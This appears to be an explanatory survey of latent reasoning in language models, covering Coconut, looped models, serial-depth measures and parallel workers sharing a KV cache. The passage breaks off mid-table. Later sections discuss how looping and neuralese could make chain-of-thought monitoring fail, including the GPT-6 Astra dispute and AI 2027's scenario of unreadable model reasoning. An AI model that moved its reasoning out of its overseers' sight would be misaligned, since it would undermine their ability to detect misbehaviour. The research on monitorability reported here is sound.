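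The proof by Zhu and colleagues leaves open whether a written chain of reasoning could take fewer steps. Someone searching on paper would need to list each category at most once, making no more than n entries, although a small transformer might not be able to carry out that procedure.

The theorem also assumes that every token's vector is at right angles to every other token's, so that names in a mixture never interfere. This requires each vector to contain at least as many numbers as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Qwen3-8B has about 37 times as many tokens as numbers in each vector, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles. Vectors that are nearly at right angles might work well enough, but the proof does not cover them. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

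Training produced something similar on small problems. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch to reason in vectors on ProsQA questions that needed three or four steps, and it answered nearly all of them correctly. Among models that wrote out their steps, a two-layer one got about 75 per cent right and a twelve-layer one 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, the models that wrote out their steps had learned from solutions that contained only the correct path, so nobody had taught them to search in writing.

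The vectors kept some alternative paths but weighted the correct one much more heavily, whereas the proof weights all paths equally. By the fourth step, the model's attention to facts on the correct path averaged 2.23, compared with 0.29 for all the facts it could have followed and 0.12 for those it could not.

### Models that ignored their own vectors

Hao and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a pretrained model from 2019 with 124 million weights. They also trained versions of it through the same stages, but either deleted the written steps without replacing them or replaced them with identical filler tokens instead of hidden states.

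| Method | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written chain | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, steps deleted | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Same stages, filler tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but so did versions that had no hidden states to reason in. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the staged training. On school mathematics, the hidden states raised the score by 10 to 12 points, but Coconut still scored well below written reasoning.

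Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested the vectors directly. They trained four pretrained models with Coconut, then removed the vectors and compared the probabilities each model gave to the two possible answers. They also trained small models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens.

| Model | With vectors | Without vectors |
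|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained, 124 million weights | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2, pretrained, 135 million | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2, pretrained, 360 million | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2, pretrained, 1.7 billion | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| From scratch, 2 layers | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 4 layers | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| From scratch, 8 layers | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| From scratch, 12 layers | 91.2% | 34.1% |

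Removing the vectors lowered the pretrained models' accuracy by at most one percentage point. To find out why, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues converted the hidden state at each reasoning step into probabilities for the names in the question. In a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next category was the most likely name until the last step, when the final answer became the most likely. In the pretrained Coconut model, the final answer was the most likely from the beginning. The model had worked out the answer while reading the question and then copied it from vector to vector.

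This shortcut may still involve reasoning. ProsQA questions need no more than six steps and GPT-2 has twelve layers, so the model might complete the search in one pass. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not investigate how the model found the answer. If it does search in one pass, the questions are too easy to show whether vectors help.

The models trained from scratch did use their vectors. The correct next category was usually the most likely name, but wrong categories that were also one step away had a substantial share of the probability, as expected under superposition. The two-layer model's accuracy varied between training runs, averaging 96.0 per cent with vectors and 30.9 per cent without them over three runs. Both 13.8 and 30.9 per cent are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. Removing the vectors may therefore also have disrupted how these models give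 their answers, in which case the drop in accuracy exaggerates how much their reasoning depended on the vectors.

Longer vectors helped much more than extra layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models with about 15 million weights each. A two-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0 per cent, while a twelve-layer model with vectors of 320 numbers scored 72.4 per cent and did almost as well without reasoning in vectors. Models with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer never scored above 68.3 per cent, however many layers they had. This fits the theorem, because Zhu and colleagues' design sets aside three separate spaces for names, so a vocabulary of 40 tokens needs vectors of more than 120 numbers. They note that a trained model could pack the names more tightly.

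### Why pretrained models settle on one token

Soft Thinking is a simpler way to give a model several options at once, because it needs no training. Instead of choosing one token, the software mixes the input lists of the likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities:

next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_k e_k,

where p is a token's probability and e is its list of numbers. If the model gives "borp" a probability of 0.6 and "fenk" 0.4, the next input is 60 per cent borp and 40 per cent fenk.

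Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. At regular intervals they replaced the mixture with its most likely token and compared the hidden states that followed. These were almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The mixtures were usually close to a single token. Their average entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, was 0.18, whereas an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. When the model did spread its probability, the candidates were often punctuation marks or prepositions, so the mixture did not represent two ways of solving the problem.

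Forcing the mixtures to weight three tokens equally did not help. The hidden states still settled on one token by the middle layers, and accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 97.1 to 94.0 per cent.

The likely cause is pretraining. At every position in ordinary text, the input is one token and only one next token is correct. The model learns to keep tokens apart and to end each pass with a confident prediction, so it treats a mixture as if it were the nearest single token. To check this, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B, whose developers released saved versions from throughout its training. The fully trained model's last layers concentrated nearly all the probability on a few tokens. A copy with random weights did not, and the effect grew steadily during training.

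Pretraining may not be the whole explanation. Some of the small models learned to solve ProsQA in writing before they learned to use vectors, and they still represented several options at once. Learning to predict tokens in one narrow task therefore does not prevent superposition, although pretraining on billions of tokens of varied text might.

### What the vectors contain when they matter

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) retrained Coconut and also tested CODI, a similar method. They confirmed that the models often gave the same answers to logic questions without any vectors. For school mathematics, where the vectors did matter, they converted each vector into its most likely tokens and looked for the steps of the expected solution.

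In one problem, Carmen spends ten minutes on each of three crosswords and five minutes on each of eight sudokus, and the model has to find the total time. The usual solution adds 30 and 40 to get 70, and all three numbers appeared among the tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered the expected steps 71 to 93 per cent of the time when the models answered correctly, but only 24 to 36 per cent of the time when they answered incorrectly. When these models succeeded, they were mostly doing the same arithmetic as a written solution, in fewer steps and without words.

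### Newer training methods

Coconut's training doesn't directly guide what its vectors contain, so a model can easily learn to ignore them. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) trained each vector to represent a particular stretch of a written solution. The target is a weighted mixture of the tokens in that stretch, with weights that depend on position so that the mixture preserves their order. With equal weights, "3 + 3" and "3 3 +" would both be two-thirds "3" and one-third "+". If each weight is half the one before, "3 + 3" is five-sevenths "3" and "3 3 +" is six-sevenths "3", so the original order is recoverable.

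Suleymanzade and colleagues tested MUX on mathematics problems with four models, and it was the best vector method in all 32 comparisons. They also proved that a single MUX vector can carry out a full step of breadth-first search, and MUX beat written reasoning on two sets of search problems. In the mathematics tests, however, each vector mostly combined consecutive words from one solution rather than holding several competing solutions.

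Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) kept alternative solutions separate in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*. Their method, RDD, learns from several correct written solutions to each question. It uses flow matching to gradually turn random numbers into a sequence of six vectors. Different random numbers lead to different lines of reasoning, and the model can try many. The table compares the methods on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH500). "Any of 512" is the share of problems for which at least one of 512 attempts was correct.

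| Model size and method | Steps | GSM8K, one try | GSM8K, any of 512 | MATH500, one try | MATH500, any of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion, written | 27 tokens | 47.5% | 89.5% | 2.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 billion, Coconut | 6 vectors | 32.5% | 59.7% | 0.8% | 13.2% |
| 0.1 billion, MUX | 6 vectors | 43.4% | 78.3% | 2.2% | 38.0% |
| 0.1 billion, RDD | 6 vectors | 40.5% | 78.6% | 1.5% | 43.4% |
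| 1.7 billion, written | 88 tokens | 55.3% | 96.7% | 7.1% | 69.2% |
| 1.7 billion, MUX | 6 vectors | 27.6% | 87.6% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| 1.7 billion, RDD | 6 vectors | 21.2% | 87.6% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

With the smaller model, RDD solved as many of the harder problems within 512 attempts as written reasoning did, using far fewer steps. But its single attempts were less accurate, and with the larger model it fell behind on every measure. The written solutions for the larger model were about three times as long, so the six vectors had to hold much more. These results do not show whether the larger model or the heavier compression caused the decline.

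In *SuperThoughts*, Xiong, Garg and colleagues (2026) used much less compression and tested larger models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. Their system combines two consecutive tokens into one input vector and predicts two tokens at each step, using a small extra module for the second. If the module's confidence falls below a threshold, such as 99.99 per cent, the system discards its prediction and the main model produces the token instead.

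On the competition problems, this shortened the 7-billion model's chain of thought from 539 steps to 357, while accuracy fell from 83.0 to 80.8 per cent. Without the confidence check, the chain shrank to 252 steps, but accuracy fell to 72.4 per cent. On the 14-billion model, shortening the chain by about 33 per cent cut the running time by about 28 per cent. The method speeds up the model's reasoning without introducing a new form of thought, and people can still read that reasoning because the model still produces every word.

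### Returning the hidden state along with the word

A model can use both words and vectors. In an ordinary transformer, each layer can use hidden states from earlier tokens through the KV cache, but only those from shallower layers. A state from layer 20, for example, is available only to layer 21 and above. To send the result of a full pass back through all the layers, the model has to output it as a token.

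Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, send the last hidden state back to the first layer together with the token:

next input = (W_H × h) ⊙ σ(W_G × e).

Here h is the hidden state, e is the token's list of numbers, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The token thus controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. This adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to produce a token.

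Models with a billion weights were trained on up to 400 billion tokens, with the feedback introduced only late in training. They matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often solved problems with shorter chains of thought.

The feedback requires extra passes over the same text during training. In one run, 75 per cent of the batches used one pass, 22 per cent used two and 3 per cent used three, for an average of 1.28. These extra passes offset some of the computation saved by training on less text. The three-pass batches were needed because without them the hidden states became unstable when the model repeated the feedback more times than it had in training.

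In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) found a similar benefit in models with 135 million to a billion weights. Their models learn to predict both the next token and the next hidden state. They outperformed ordinary models trained on the same amount of text, and matched or outperformed them when given equal computation.

These are the most promising results for pretrained models, but they do not depend on superposition. A returned state could help by carrying one intermediate result more precisely than a word can, even if it never holds two competing ideas. Wang and colleagues also point out that the feedback does not make the model deeper. Each token still takes one pass through the layers, whereas looped models repeat layers before producing a token.

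### People also think without words

People can also reason without words, so this ability is not unique to digital minds. Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive scientist at MIT, describes the evidence in a Nautilus interview, *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026). Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still do mathematics, find their way around, judge social situations and solve sudoku puzzles. Brain scans of healthy people show that language areas are active when they speak or read but inactive when they solve a mathematics problem or work out what somebody else believes. Many people also report having no inner voice.

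Hao and colleagues cite earlier work by Fedorenko's group as a reason to let models reason outside language. On this view, Coconut gives a model an ability that people already have, and an ordinary chain of thought is the more unusual way to reason. The evidence from people with aphasia is limited because they had learned a language before they lost it, and that language might have shaped how they think. It also doesn't establish what form wordless thought takes. Fedorenko says the field's best current guess is that much of it resembles pieces of computer code, which would be quite different from a mixture of alternatives in one vector.

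Holding many exact alternatives at once is a stronger candidate for a difference in kind. The last vector in the search for Tom contains six names, more than the four or five chunks that Bostrom says human working memory can hold, and a longer vector could hold hundreds. So far, the best evidence that models learn to hold many alternatives at once comes from small models and artificial puzzles. A person with a pencil could list the same names and reach the same answer, so for a puzzle of this size the advantage is only speed. The ability would matter more in problems where the alternatives are too numerous or too complicated to write down.

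People also have to put a thought into words before someone else can help with it, even if the thought is what Fedorenko describes as half-formed, such as a partial intuition. Copies of a model in LatentMAS can skip that step, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether doing so helps with ideas that are hard to express.

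## Looped models and GPT-6 Astra: more thinking before each word

Making a model deeper also lets it reason more without writing. A looped model does this by running the same layers more than once before it produces a token. By the summer of 2026, several small open models worked this way. In September, a report that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra started a public argument about whether people could still follow how such models reason.

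### Why each token gets only so many steps

Some long calculations need very few steps if enough workers share them. Workers can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding pairs simultaneously, which leaves 512 numbers after the first round, 256 after the second, and so on. Other calculations don't divide up like this, because each step needs the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. An ordinary computer can solve a standard version of this problem in a reasonable time. But if widely held conjectures are right, a system that takes only a few steps in a row cannot, even with a huge number of parallel workers.

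In each pass through its layers, a language model does a huge number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence. It has to write a token before the next pass can build on the result, so a thousand tokens of reasoning can chain together up to a thousand passes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much a model can do between one readable token and the next. They break its arithmetic into operations on at most two numbers and count the operations in the longest chain. They call this count opaque serial depth. For example, multiplying two lists of 4,096 numbers pairwise and adding the products takes 13 steps, one for all the multiplications and 12 for the sum. By this count, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most 4,490 and the largest at most 11,662.

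Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different version of the measure and give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

L is the number of layers, d the length of a hidden state and S the length of the text in tokens. For Qwen3-8B reading 32,768 tokens, this gives 36 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,880 steps. The earlier figure of 180 steps for the same model is smaller because it counts each whole matrix multiplication as one step.

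By the same formula, looping Qwen3-8B so that all its layers run twice would double its depth, whereas doubling the length of its hidden states would raise it by only 5 per cent. Developers have made models much larger in recent years, but Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly.

### Huginn, Nanbeige and Ouro

Reusing layers goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights. Each token goes through two opening layers, then repeatedly through four shared layers, then through two closing layers. With 32 passes through the shared layers, Huginn runs 132 layers but stores the weights of eight.

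Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes at random during training, so whoever runs Huginn can choose 8, 32 or 64. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes in a September 2026 article that the benefit of extra passes depended on the task. Scores on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight passes, while scores in school mathematics and programming improved with more. Extra thought before each word is not in itself a difference in kind, since people can also pause to think before they speak. But nobody can set the length of a person's pause before every word in advance, as Huginn's operator can.

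Nanbeige4.2-3B, which a laboratory at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released in July 2026, has a simpler design. It has 22 layers with about three billion weights. The hidden states pass from layer 1 to layer 22 twice, so the model runs 44 layers before it produces a token. The technical report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), found that training with the loop from the beginning worked significantly better than adding one to a finished model.

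Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 92.7 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems before any fine-tuning, compared with 85.9 for an earlier Nanbeige model of the same size. On graduate-level science questions it scored 53.3 per cent, compared with 36.2. However, the laboratory also used more and better training data, so these scores don't show how much the loop contributed.

ByteDance's Ouro repeats its layers more often. The larger version has 2.6 billion weights in 48 layers and runs every layer four times, so each token goes through 192 layer computations. A small extra component can select the output of an earlier pass, although Raschka points out that the released software still computes all four.

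*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced Ouro, reports that its two models matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights. The amount of computation used in training makes this less surprising. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that training a model of 2.6 billion weights with four passes takes about as much computation as training an ordinary model of 10.4 billion.

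### Better reasoning, little more knowledge

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, tested what the extra passes add. They trained two ordinary models, one with 28 layers and one with 112, and looped models that stored 28 layers but ran 112. In the version shown below, the first eight and last eight layers ran once, and the 12 between them ran eight times. The last column shows what share of the gap between the two ordinary models looping closed.

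| Test | 28 layers | 28 layers, looped to 112 | 112 separate layers | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |
| Questions about a given passage (DROP) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 81% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 49% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |

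The looped model did almost as well as the model with 112 separate layers when the question contained the necessary facts and the hard part was working through them. It did much worse when it had to recall facts. Looping adds no weights, so we would expect this result if knowledge takes up room in the weights, as Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per weight implies.

Other experiments support this explanation. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which repeating layers barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step mathematics problems. Ouro's developers also concluded that looping helped their models use knowledge without increasing how much they could store.

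The choice of which layers to repeat matters. When Huang and colleagues also tried running all 28 layers four times, as Ouro does, the model scored 20.8 on competition mathematics, 12 points below the model that repeated only its middle layers, though the two were almost level on trivia. Huang and colleagues suggest that the opening layers specialise in processing the input and the closing layers in producing the output, which leaves the middle layers free to refine intermediate results.

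### What a repeated layer is worth

The looped model in the table needed about as much computation as the one with 112 separate layers and scored lower on every test. Its advantage was storing only a quarter as many weights. For a company with plenty of memory, a looped model is worthwhile only if it beats an ordinary model that costs the same to train.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a price on a repeated layer. All their models ran 20 layers per token, but the looped ones achieved this with fewer different layers. One version, for example, had two opening layers, two closing layers and four middle layers that ran four times. From 116 training runs they derived the formula

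effective size = N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop,

where N_once is the number of weights in the layers that run once, N_loop is the number in the repeated layers and r is the number of passes. If the exponent were 1, a repeated layer would be as good as a new one, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. With an exponent of 0.46, running a layer twice is worth 1.38 separate layers and running it four times is worth 1.89, even though the layer's computation doubles or quadruples. A looped model with 410 million weights and four passes performed about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

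*SMELT* (2026), a study by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions, argues that the looped models in this comparison may have done worse because they had fewer weights, rather than because of looping. Schwethelm and colleagues had given them fewer weights to keep the computation equal. The SMELT researchers avoided this problem by using mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them, so adding experts increases the number of weights but hardly changes the computation per token.

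In one comparison, the ordinary model had 12 layers, hidden states of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped version ran its middle six layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers shortened the hidden states to 1,056 numbers. This removed weights, which they replaced by raising the number of experts to 288. The two models were then within 4 per cent of each other in computation, number of weights and KV cache size.

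Under these conditions, the looped models reached the same accuracy in predicting text with 6.8 to 18.0 per cent less training computation, and the saving was larger at the higher of the two budgets tested. The estimates are uncertain; the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 18.0 per cent figure runs from 8 to 28 per cent. The largest model had 54 billion weights, and SMELT warns that predicting the effect at much larger budgets would require training runs at those scales.

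Gao and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing models that took the same time to train. Their Loopie models run each layer twice before moving to the next. Because a looped model stores fewer layers, it leaves more memory free during training for larger batches, which the chips can process more efficiently. Gao and colleagues used the time saved to make the model bigger. Their model with 20 billion weights performed better than an ordinary one with 30 billion and took about as long to train, although it did about 42 per cent more arithmetic per token.

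### When another pass stops helping

SMELT, Loopie and Nanbeige all use two passes. In the SMELT experiments, three or four passes still beat an ordinary model but did worse than two, because the researchers had to shorten the hidden states with each extra pass to stay within a fixed budget. The Nanbeige laboratory had no fixed budget, but found that more passes brought only marginal gains and made training slower and less stable.

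In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a much sharper change. They trained programming models with seven billion weights and different numbers of passes. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the model with one pass solved 43.0 per cent of the tasks, the model with two solved 64.4 per cent, and the model with three solved only 27.6 per cent.

That collapse is probably specific to their design. In ordinary looping, each pass must wait for the previous one to finish, so the time per token grows in proportion to the number of passes. Yang and colleagues avoided most of this delay by running the passes side by side, which meant giving each token its own starting representation plus the previous pass's result for the token before it, instead of the result for the token itself. This mismatch, which ordinary loops don't have, does about the same harm at each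 pass, while the benefit of each additional pass shrinks, so by the third pass the harm outweighs the benefit.

Looping also takes up memory, because the second pass produces its own keys and values. A model that runs 22 layers twice needs as large a KV cache as one with 44 layers. The Nanbeige laboratory tried letting both passes share one cache, but the model gained less from looping. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the doubled memory for attention made the model unsuitable for work as an agent on Apple computers, even after he fixed several software faults. He had to process long inputs in pieces, which let him fit 2.7 times as much text into 32 gigabytes.

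Giving extra passes only to the tokens that need them may work better. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added a second pass to a small Qwen3 model and compared its predictions after each pass. The second pass made almost no difference for 52 per cent of tokens, made the prediction worse for 22 per cent, and clearly helped only about a quarter.

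You et al. then trained a small component to decide, after each pass, whether a token should have another. The original design without looping averaged 37.7 per cent on ten tests. Running every token through four passes, as Ouro does, took 3.75 times as much computation per token and lowered the average to 36.4 per cent. The selective model could use up to eight passes per token, but it took 2.37 times as much computation as the original and averaged 42.5 per cent. The limit of about two useful passes may therefore apply mainly to models that use the same number of passes for every token.

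### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Developers can look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought by reading it or having another program check it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls this a unique opportunity for safety, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one. The opportunity depends partly on the model's depth, because a model that can't complete a long plan between one token and the next has to write some of it down.

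In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers, all else equal, prefer designs in which a model must write out its reasoning to work through long sequences of steps. OpenAI helped found the forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies.

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded with expletives.

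Greenblatt explains his reasons most clearly in the paper on serial depth he wrote with Sheffield and others. Once a developer has built a looped model, it can easily make the model deeper by adding passes. Even doubling the depth would match years of growth at the rate of ordinary models. Hashim adds that some researchers object to any step, however small, that gives up readable reasoning for better performance, because they want a norm that no company does this. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's group, had already described a possible result of such steps, in which the leading company's models stop reasoning in text and the researchers can no longer read their thoughts directly.

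Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "confused reporting" from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's latest models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra can't do much more than GPT-4 between one token and the next, and still has to write out long reasoning. Pachocki also said that monitoring of written reasoning was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

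He did not confirm or deny that Astra used looping, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's statement. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still wrote only that some reporting suggested looping. Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

His figure is compatible with a large increase in depth over more recent models. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4. That increase would be unusual, but Astra's depth would still be far below what a model could reach by reasoning in hidden states throughout a long answer.

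When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company took the trend seriously and was still investigating it. It also found that Astra behaved better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

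Raschka thinks that Astra probably does use looping but doubts that this made its reasoning harder to monitor. Astra's system card, OpenAI's longer safety document, links the decline in monitorability mostly to shorter and less informative chains of thought. More capable models often write less because they have fewer mistakes to correct. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, yet few people would call Sol much less interpretable for that reason. He also thinks that better training and data explain most of Astra's success.

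His argument shows that looping may not be the cause, but doesn't rule it out. Extra passes could help a model use a shorter chain of thought, which would give a monitor less to read. Comparing Astra with Sol can't separate these causes, because OpenAI also changed the training data and methods. A clearer test would be to train the same model with and without looping and measure how well monitors could follow each version.

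The closest published evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' models, which feed hidden states back into the model along with words instead of looping. Raschka reports that these models had shorter chains of thought at first, but not after they were trained to follow instructions. Raschka also reports that the experiment did not show whether the shorter chains were less faithful to the models' actual reasoning.

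A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to publish evidence of how design and training affect the ability to monitor their models. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood, say companies should also report their models' depth. A company could do this without revealing its model's design by giving the depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's depth.

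### Measuring what a model can do unread

Calculating unwritten depth requires deciding which parts of a model's output count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count text if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. The developer must not have added new kinds of output, such as hidden states, or trained the model to use its words as a code for something else. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during normal training still counts as readable. This definition lets a company calculate the depth before training begins, but a low figure does not guarantee that anyone can understand what the model writes.

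This choice matters a lot for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines a whole text in rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its unwritten depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if its intermediate states count as readable, and 28.6 times if they do not.

Depth also sets only an upper limit, and a model may use very little of it. A more direct test is to forbid the chain of thought and see what the model can still do. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates frontier models' "time horizons" under this restriction. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, usually measured by how long they take people. Sheffield and colleagues recommend using such tests alongside depth, since training alone might improve a model's unwritten reasoning.

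### The case for and against neuralese

Looping is a limited step towards neuralese, which *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* defines as reasoning in long chains of internal steps that people can't read. The article sets the threshold at 10,000 substantial operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, with no readable text in between. At five operations per layer, Nanbeige4.2-3B performs 220 operations before each token and Ouro performs 960. Even Huginn with 64 passes performs only 1,300.

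A model that passes its hidden state from one position to the next, as Coconut does, can easily exceed the threshold, because each step adds another full pass to the unread chain. At 180 operations per pass, a model the size of Qwen3-8B would need only 56 steps to exceed it, and a long chain of thought can have many thousands.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the fictional leading company makes this change in March 2027. *AI 2027* suggests that real companies had not yet done so because the gains did not justify the less efficient training. It predicts that this will change as methods improve and companies spend a larger share of their computation on post-training, the stage in which a model practises tasks after learning to predict text.

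Slow training is one of the strongest arguments against neuralese. Models that pass hidden states from token to token, such as Coconut, are slow to train because the computer can't process a whole text at once. A looped model avoids this problem because it is in effect a deeper transformer with repeated weights, so it can still process all the tokens together during training. This helps explain why looped models have already reached tens of billions of weights, while models that pass hidden states between tokens have mostly remained small.

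The problem is less serious in post-training, where a model usually has to write its answer one token at a time anyway. *13 Arguments* estimates that companies once used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, but says xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 suggested roughly equal amounts. If that trend continues, slower pretraining will matter less.

Extra depth also limits how much a model can learn in a given time. Companies rarely train a model for more than about six months, and a deeper model takes longer to process each batch of text, so it gets fewer updates. Larger batches can make up for this, but beyond a certain size their benefit falls sharply.

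Another argument against neuralese is that models learn to reason largely from text in which people have written out their steps, and no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists. A model that thinks in vectors must also translate its conclusions into words or code before anyone can use them. Written steps may be more reliable, too, because choosing a definite word can remove small errors that would otherwise build up in a hidden state.

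On the other hand, a model that can reason in both hidden states and text can do everything a text-only model can, and can use hidden states whenever they work better, so in principle neuralese can only add to a model's abilities. *13 Arguments* also calls it hard to believe that the best language for a machine would consist of tokens based on human speech sounds. But an advantage in principle does not show that training would produce a better way to reason, or that the improvement would outweigh the drawbacks.

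Companies have commercial reasons to keep a model's reasoning readable. Customers use it to work out why a model misunderstood an instruction, and developers use it to build filters against misuse and to train other models. A reader of *13 Arguments* adds that the model also benefits, because it can reread a written solution, find the step that went wrong and learn from a corrected version, which might be much harder with a record of hidden states.

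These reasons may hold only while the difference in ability is small. *13 Arguments* doubts that companies would keep readable reasoning for long if neuralese models were much more capable, and another reader expects every company to adopt neuralese in that case, including those most concerned about safety. The author was not confident about which side would win, but thought text-based transformers somewhat more likely to last than two prediction markets implied.

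## Many parallel threads and one shared memory

A looped model spends more computation on each word, but a developer can also run several copies of a model on the same problem at once. Copies that send each other finished reports work like a committee, only faster. But Sotala and Valpola's test for a merged mind requires that anything one part can recall be available to the others without their asking. In 2025, two research groups came close to this by letting each copy of a language model read what the others were writing before they had finished the sentence.

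### What each thread can read, and when

In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) ran several copies of one model, called workers, on a shared KV cache. With two workers, Alice and Bob, Alice's context contains the question and every paragraph that either worker has finished, then the paragraph Bob is still writing, and last her own unfinished paragraph. Bob's context has the last two parts swapped. When a worker finishes a paragraph, the software moves it to the end of the common history, like a message in a group chat. Without this step, thousands of tokens would soon separate each worker from the other's latest work, and the workers would attend less to each other's work.

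The same token therefore sits at different positions for Alice and for Bob, and a model's keys normally depend on position. Recomputing every token for every worker would be slow, because the cost of each step would grow with the cube of the number of workers. Most modern models encode position by rotating the keys and the queries (the numbers that attention compares with the keys), so a match depends only on the distance between two tokens:

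ρ(q, i) · ρ(k, j) = ρ(q, i − j) · k.

Here q is the query for the current token at position i, k is the key for an earlier token at position j, and ρ is the rotation. Shifting both positions by the same amount doesn't change how well a query and key match, so a query at position 900 matches a key at position 700 exactly as it would if they were at positions 200 and 0. The software can therefore store each block of text once and rotate only the current query.

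In *Group Think*, Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues (2025) used one model to run several "thinkers" at once. Each thinker has its own range of token positions, such as 110 to 169 for the first and 170 to 219 for the second. At every step, the model adds one token to each range, and each new token can draw on everything the thinkers have written so far.

| Arrangement | What a thread can read of the others' work | When |
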